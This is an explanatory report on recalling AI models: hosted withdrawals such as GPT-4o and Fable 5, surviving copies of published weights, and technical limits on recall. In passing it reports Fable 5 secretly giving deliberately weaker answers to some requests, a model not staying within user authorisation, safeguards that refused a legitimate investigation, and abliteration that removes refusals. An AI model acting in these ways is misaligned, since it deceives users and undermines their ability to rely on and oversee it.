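Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a completion rate in its account of these withdrawals. The closest figure comes from OpenAI, which said in January 2026 that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company cited this to justify retiring the model, not to measure how far the retirement had progressed. The figure covers ChatGPT users and excludes the API. Free users could no longer choose the model, so if OpenAI counted them in the total, the share among people who had the choice was higher. Even if ChatGPT had only the 500 million active users that Neowin reported in April 2025, 0.1% would be 500,000 people.

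Many of the 0.1% of users who still chose GPT-4o were attached to it, whereas car owners who miss a recall are probably much like other owners of old cars. A Syracuse University researcher found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of the posts from a campaign to save the model. If the main hazard was emotional dependence, these remaining users could have accounted for far more than 0.1% of the risk.

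On April 29, 2025, Altman posted that the rollback was 100% complete for free users but not yet finished for paying users. This was in effect a completion rate for each group, lacking only the percentage for paying users, and it shows that a provider can produce such figures within hours.

Outsiders can verify part of a withdrawal. Anyone with an API account could send a request to Fable 5 on the night of June 12 and get an error. But if a provider replaces a model without an error message, users can't easily tell which model is answering. AI Central reports that Fable 5 originally gave deliberately weaker answers to some requests about developing AI models, without telling the user. Developers learned of this from a paragraph on page 13 of a 319-page document. Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to make every such switch visible. A provider that can weaken a model unnoticed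 could also leave a faulty version running unnoticed, so a public completion rate would require an auditor with access to the records of the provider and its cloud partners.

### How fast to withdraw a model

Withdrawing or rolling back a model quickly matters most when every request adds to the harm. A faulty model can affect far more people than a faulty car because it can give the same bad answer to millions of users in a day. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. They recommend that some measures start automatically, without waiting for a manager's approval.

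Abrupt withdrawal can also do harm. ServeTheHome, a technology site, reported that the loss of Fable 5 stopped one of its software projects because the older Claude models were much less accurate at the task. Some companies that use AI models for customer support, programming or data analysis lost a working part of their business within an evening. Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian security company Indusface, told Business Standard that the shutdown broke the assumption that the best technology "stays available to anyone who licenses it". The damage was limited because Anthropic's other models kept running, so customers who had used Fable 5 for three days could go back to the model they had used the week before.

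Some GPT-4o users felt losing the model as a personal loss. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and he called its removal "evil". People who support those with delusions consider this emotional bond with the model dangerous. The recall of Philips breathing machines posed a similar dilemma, but in that case doctors could compare the risks. No one has published a comparison of GPT-4o's users before and after its retirement, so it isn't known whether retiring the model helped more people than it hurt.

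A provider can withdraw a model from most users immediately and give a short extension to those who would be in danger without it, such as hospitals or emergency services. O'Brien and colleagues favour this approach and suggest contacting such customers first. But attackers could use any exception to reach the model. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a company decides against keeping a dangerous model available to approved customers because attackers could take over their accounts.

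The record fits their worry that a model becomes harder to withdraw as more people come to rely on it:

| Model or version | Time in use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tay | 16 hours | Shut down |
| Galactica | 3 days | Shut down |
| Fable 5 | 3 days | Off within hours, back on July 1 |
| GPT-4o update | 4 days | Rolled back in about a day |
| GPT-4o, first removal | About 15 months | Back within a day for paying users |
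| GPT-4o, second removal | About 21 months | Retired from ChatGPT in stages, still offered in the API |

All four withdrawals that took effect quickly and completely involved releases that were a few days old and for which users had an obvious substitute or little need. The cases are few and well known, and Anthropic acted under an order, so its shutdown shows that a provider can move fast but not that it would choose to. How providers would act if they found a serious danger in a model that thousands of companies had used for a year is still untested.

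Some providers limit a model's release before people depend on it, so no one has to give up a model they are using. In June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios. In September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

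Easy withdrawal also makes mistaken withdrawals easier. A car recall takes the manufacturer months of work, which gives regulators a reason to collect evidence first. The Fable 5 order took effect in an evening, and Anthropic says the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company argued that applying the same standard to every provider would halt almost all new models. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended putting national security first, writing that some things matter more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

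The two sides disagree more about how the government should use this power than about the power itself. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models under a process set out in law. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, took a similar view in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, saying such decisions need protection from "impulse and political favoritism". The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so outsiders had reason to ask whether safety was the only motive. The EU's AI Act does set out a process for such decisions.

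## Copies that the provider cannot reach

Once a model's weights (its trained parameters) are on somebody else's machine, a recall works only if that person deletes or replaces them. Microsoft has tried twice to take back published weights, and the New York company Runway has tried once. In the summer of 2026, copies of all three models were still online.

### Where the weights can go

Weights leave a provider's servers in four main ways, and each leaves the recall in different hands:

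| Where the weights are | Who would have to act | Who could count the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Published for download | The developer, every site with a copy, and everyone who kept one | Nobody |
| On a customer's own servers, under a contract | The customer's staff | The provider, if the contract requires reports |
| Inside phones and other products | The product's maker, and sometimes the owner | The maker, for products that connect to it |
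| In versions that others have fine-tuned | The author of each version and everyone who uses it | Nobody, though hosting sites can list versions whose authors name the original |

A company that buys a model to run on its own servers, often to keep its data in-house, is fairly easy to reach because the provider has a customer list and can write to each customer, as a device manufacturer writes to hospitals. The customer's staff still have to delete the files and any backups, and the provider normally has to take their word that they did.

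Companies that run open-weight models need no such contract. Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* reports that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed using Chinese open-weight models in production, and puts the saving over American models at 60% to 90%. The licence for GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, does not require users to register. If its developer, Z.ai, found a dangerous fault, it would have no complete list of users to notify.

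A manufacturer that updates its phones, cars or other products over the air could replace a faulty model much as Tesla replaced its Autosteer software, and a similarly small share would probably remain unfixed. But owners can also install models on these products themselves. *VibeVoice CoreAI* is a speech model that Microsoft withdrew and somebody else converted to run directly on Apple computers. Microsoft has no connection to those computers, and Apple did not supply the model.

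Removing an app from app stores does not remove copies of the model behind it. South Korea temporarily took the DeepSeek chatbot out of its app stores over allegations that the company had sent user data to China without consent. That kept new users from installing the app, but DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model, which anyone could still get elsewhere.

Fine-tuned versions are harder still to trace, because each has its own author. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Only 18 came directly from IBM's model, and 13 of those were quantized versions, which store the model's numbers less precisely so that it fits on a smaller machine. If IBM contacted only the people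 who made those 18, it would miss the other 128. The map also omits descendants whose authors did not document where they came from.

A fault in the original may or may not survive fine-tuning, so a recall would also require somebody to test each version.

### Attempts to take back published weights

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, on April 15, 2024, and deleted it within hours. According to Android Authority, the team apologised the next day for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which was required before release. By then several people had downloaded the model and reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

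Businesses also kept the model available. OctoAI, which ran models for customers, launched WizardLM-2 at almost the same time as Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept the model up and published its own test results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Featherless, another commercial host, still listed the model in May 2026 (*WizardLM 2 8x22B*, 2024). In July 2026, more than two years after Microsoft deleted the original, one re-upload on Hugging Face, alpindale's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Microsoft withdrew the model over a missed test, not a known danger, so none of this shows that the copies did harm.

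Runway's case involved a more serious hazard and a model that had been public for almost two years, the text-to-image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The Stanford Internet Observatory had found links to sexual images of children in a database used to train such models, and it called an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery". Runway removed that version from Hugging Face in late August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Days earlier, David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher, had asked the company why it was still available. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained.

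The removal barely reduced the model's availability. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's download records to rank the models created between August 2024 and August 2025. A repository (a model's page and files) named stable-diffusion-v1-5 came second with 2.4% of downloads, and one labeled as its archive had 1.1%. Both must be re-uploads, because Runway's own repository dated from 2022. Together they had 3.5% of downloads, more than the top model, DeepSeek-R1, at 2.8%.

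Some of these downloads probably came from software that fetches the model automatically, but people also looked for it. In July 2025 aki0327 got an error message on Runway's old page and asked for help on Hugging Face's forum, in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*. Another user pointed to a repository "with the same content". In August 2026 Hugging Face still hosted flishh's mirror, described in *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. A fine-tuned version, whosouravsharma's *diffusiondb-sd15-lora*, was still listed with Runway's deleted repository as its base.

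The most recent of the three cases is VibeVoice, which can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four synthetic voices. Microsoft released it on August 25, 2025, and removed the text-to-speech code 11 days later, after finding uses "inconsistent with the stated intent", according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). It also withdrew the larger, 7-billion-parameter version. But *VibeVoice-TTS*, a copy of Microsoft's documentation from September 2026, still linked to the smaller version.

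At least one user had saved the larger version of VibeVoice by September 4, 2025. A later collection of copies, *vibevoice-models*, includes it under Microsoft's original licence. In August 2026 Hugging Face also hosted *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, the same model in a format that works with the Transformers software library.

Microsoft had added safeguards to VibeVoice, including a spoken notice that the audio is AI-generated, an inaudible watermark, and logging of users' requests to detect abuse. According to the collection's description, these safeguards are part of the weights and survive in the copies. That may be true of the notice and the watermark, but weights can't keep a log, so logging depends on whoever runs the model.

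WizardLM-2 was public for a few hours, VibeVoice for under two weeks and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for almost two years, and copies of all three survived. Withdrawing a model quickly helps much less when its weights have been published than it did with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, because one person with a complete copy can put the model back online.

### The unknown number of copies

Developers now distribute open-weight models on a much larger scale than when Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads by January 2026 and that developers had built 113,000 variants of them. Chinese models account for 41% of Hugging Face downloads,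 according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026), so a regulator in Washington or Brussels would often have to deal with a foreign developer.

Companies keep releasing open-weight models. The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, as The Next Web reported, and Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo, according to The Rundown AI. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. A dangerous ability that first appears in a hosted model, which its provider can withdraw, may therefore appear within a year in an open-weight model, whose downloaded copies nobody can withdraw.

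Download figures are a poor guide to the number of copies. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts requests for certain files on its own servers and gets no information from the user. The count therefore doesn't show whether someone kept the model, deleted it or passed it on. According to a forum answer in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models*, a model can also show zero downloads if users' software skips the counted files, while copying a whole repository can count several times. *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* records that in July 2026 users noticed some all-time totals falling from day to day.

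Longpre and colleagues tried to correct for repeated downloads by counting each user at most once a day for each model, but still found that outdated software kept downloading old models that hardly anyone used. A search for Stable Diffusion could also easily miss some copies, such as hyliu's *sd1.5backup*, which is a single compressed file called "runway.tar.gz".

A completion rate requires counts of the units remedied and the units in use, and a developer of published weights has neither. Suppose a hypothetical model has 100,000 downloads and 10,000 people delete it when the developer asks. If automated software and people who had already discarded the model accounted for 85,000 of the downloads, 15,000 copies were in use and the completion rate is 67%. If users instead kept every download and installed it on five machines on average, 500,000 copies were in use and the rate is 2%. Nobody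 could tell which rate was right, and in practice the developer wouldn't know about the 10,000 deletions either, because nobody has to report them.

The request count that suits hosted models would be even more misleading for private copies. These send no requests to the developer, so the completion rate would reach 100% as soon as the developer switched off its own version, even if private copies were still in use.

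Car recalls have the advantage of starting with a roughly accurate count of the affected cars. Each car has a unique identification number and a registration, and the manufacturer knows how many cars it built and which ones it has repaired, although its letters often miss the current owner. The number of cars that need repair can only fall, because a recalled car can't be duplicated, whereas the number of copies of an AI model can keep rising after its withdrawal. Publicity about the withdrawal may speed this up.

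Governments can also refuse to register an unrepaired car, as Australia did, but nobody needs a registration to run a model on their own computer.

### Legal and technical ways to reach the copies

A developer could try to revoke the licence that lets people use and share the weights. This would not have worked for WizardLM-2, because its Apache 2.0 licence grants a copyright permission that is explicitly perpetual and irrevocable. VibeVoice had the similarly permissive MIT licence, which people who share copies rely on. The uploader of *VibeVoice 7B* invites any rights holder who reads the licence differently to file a copyright complaint with Hugging Face.

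Future licences could require users to delete a model when notified. Large companies would probably comply, because they have lawyers and something to lose, but a criminal with a copy at home would not. The requirement would also tend to drop out of the licence as people adapted the model. Laufer and colleagues found that licences drift from restrictive to permissive terms with each generation of adapted models, sometimes in violation of the original licence. Longpre and colleagues found that, in a sample of the most downloaded models, 31% of downloads in 2025 were of models with no documented licence.

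Hosting sites can remove copies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such removals as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but notes that no one can roll back all existing copies. Download figures support the view that removals help. Three groups that repackage models for easier use account for more than 22% of recent Hugging Face downloads, so a few organisations could cut off a large part of the supply.

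So far, sites have removed models inconsistently. Hugging Face prohibits models designed for cyberattacks, and in early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that its author advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". (Abliteration removes the part of a model that makes it refuse harmful requests.) *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that the site still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same author and similar models by others. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models whose makers labeled them as having no safeguards. Earlier, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company had removed voice models of the Chinese president but kept similar ones of Joe Biden.

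Hugging Face has also been slow to act on third-party claims. After an earlier request to take down Stable Diffusion 1.5 over ownership of the rights, it flagged the repository and waited for a formal legal request (*Legal issue(s)*). Waiting protects uploaders from false claims but gives others time to make copies.

Advance notice creates the same problem. In May 2025 Civitai, another model-sharing site, announced a ban on models that imitate real people, which users had used to make nonconsensual pornography, and gave uploaders a short time before removal. Users organised to archive the models and put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A business that uses a hosted model needs notice to prepare for its withdrawal, but notice before a removal of weights gives people time to save copies.

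A site would have to recognise copies to remove them consistently. It can find exact copies by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file. *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, by ZXC172, directs users to a file with the same hash as Runway's original. But compressing, converting or fine-tuning a model changes the hash. Developers can hide a watermark in the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that quantization, fine-tuning and merging with other models can make current watermarks undetectable. Statistical tests can show whether one model descends from another, but checking all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, and some results would be wrong.

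Another proposal is to have a model contact its developer before it runs, so that the developer could refuse permission after a recall. If the check is ordinary software, a user who has the weights can delete it. Casper and colleagues describe two designs that are harder to defeat:

- **Hardware locking** ties a model to particular secure chips, which run it only after verifying that it is allowed. This requires specialised hardware that most users don't have, and the researchers expect it to be useful only in niche applications.
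- **Split deployment** gives users most of the model but keeps some of its layers on the developer's server. If the developer stops running those layers, the users' part no longer works. But the constant traffic between the two slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Researchers don't yet know how large it must be to be safe.

Expiry dates on weights would have the same problem. Weights are lists of numbers and cannot check the date, so the surrounding software has to enforce the expiry date, and users can remove that check.

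Homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with data it can't read, could let a developer disable copies of a model that are out of its reach. The developer would publish only an encrypted model, and only the developer could encrypt users' questions for it. Users would then need the developer for every request, and the model would become useless when the developer stopped responding. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but Mistral Large 4 has at least ten thousand times as many.

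None of these designs would help with models that are already public. They would also remove much of what makes open weights useful, because users could no longer run the whole model independently. Casper and colleagues suggest them as steps a developer could take before a full release.

### The case for models that nobody can switch off

Some users want a model that its developer can't withdraw or restrict. In July 2026 Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by an AI agent, which later turned out to be running on OpenAI models. Leading commercial models refused to help because their safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack. The company used GLM 5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). A refusal is different from a withdrawal, but both result from the provider's control over the model, and either can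 leave a user without it in an emergency.

The same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models. They accepted that the risks were real but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models, but the Hugging Face incident supports their argument.

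Applications also break when a provider retires a hosted model. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) searched public code for changes that moved applications off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, when the application had already begun to fail. Providers had given two weeks to a year of notice. Many developers apparently missed or ignored it, much as car owners ignore recall letters, but the shutdown forced them to act. An application running its own copy of a model would have kept working, even if the model was dangerous.

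Losing access to models also hinders research. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models tested between May 30 and June 11, 2026 were no longer available to the researchers by August 17, so nobody could repeat the study as designed. One of the ten was a version of Gemma 3, which has open weights, so another researcher could still download and run it, though perhaps not with exactly the same settings.

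Despite these benefits, a developer can't see or stop misuse of a private copy. Because Claude runs under Anthropic's control, the company was able to ban users whose work with the model could have supported biological weapons development. CBS News quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, as saying that the safeguards on open-weight models can be bypassed and are "effectively meaningless".

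The harm from surviving copies depends on the hazard. An outdated model that sometimes makes things up does limited harm, and some people will have good reasons to keep it. If a model can give substantial help with a biological weapon, one surviving copy may be too many, and the developer can reliably prevent this only before publishing the model. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that this has greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks in some experiments, although one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective.

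A developer can also host a model for some months, watch how people use it, and publish the weights only if no serious problem appears. Until then, the developer can still withdraw the model completely. Alibaba now keeps its most capable models on its own servers, apparently for commercial reasons, and so can still withdraw them. Casper and colleagues searched the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families from 2025, and of several image and video generators. They found no mention of such staged releases or of any method of tracing copies after release, though some developers may use these measures without reporting them.
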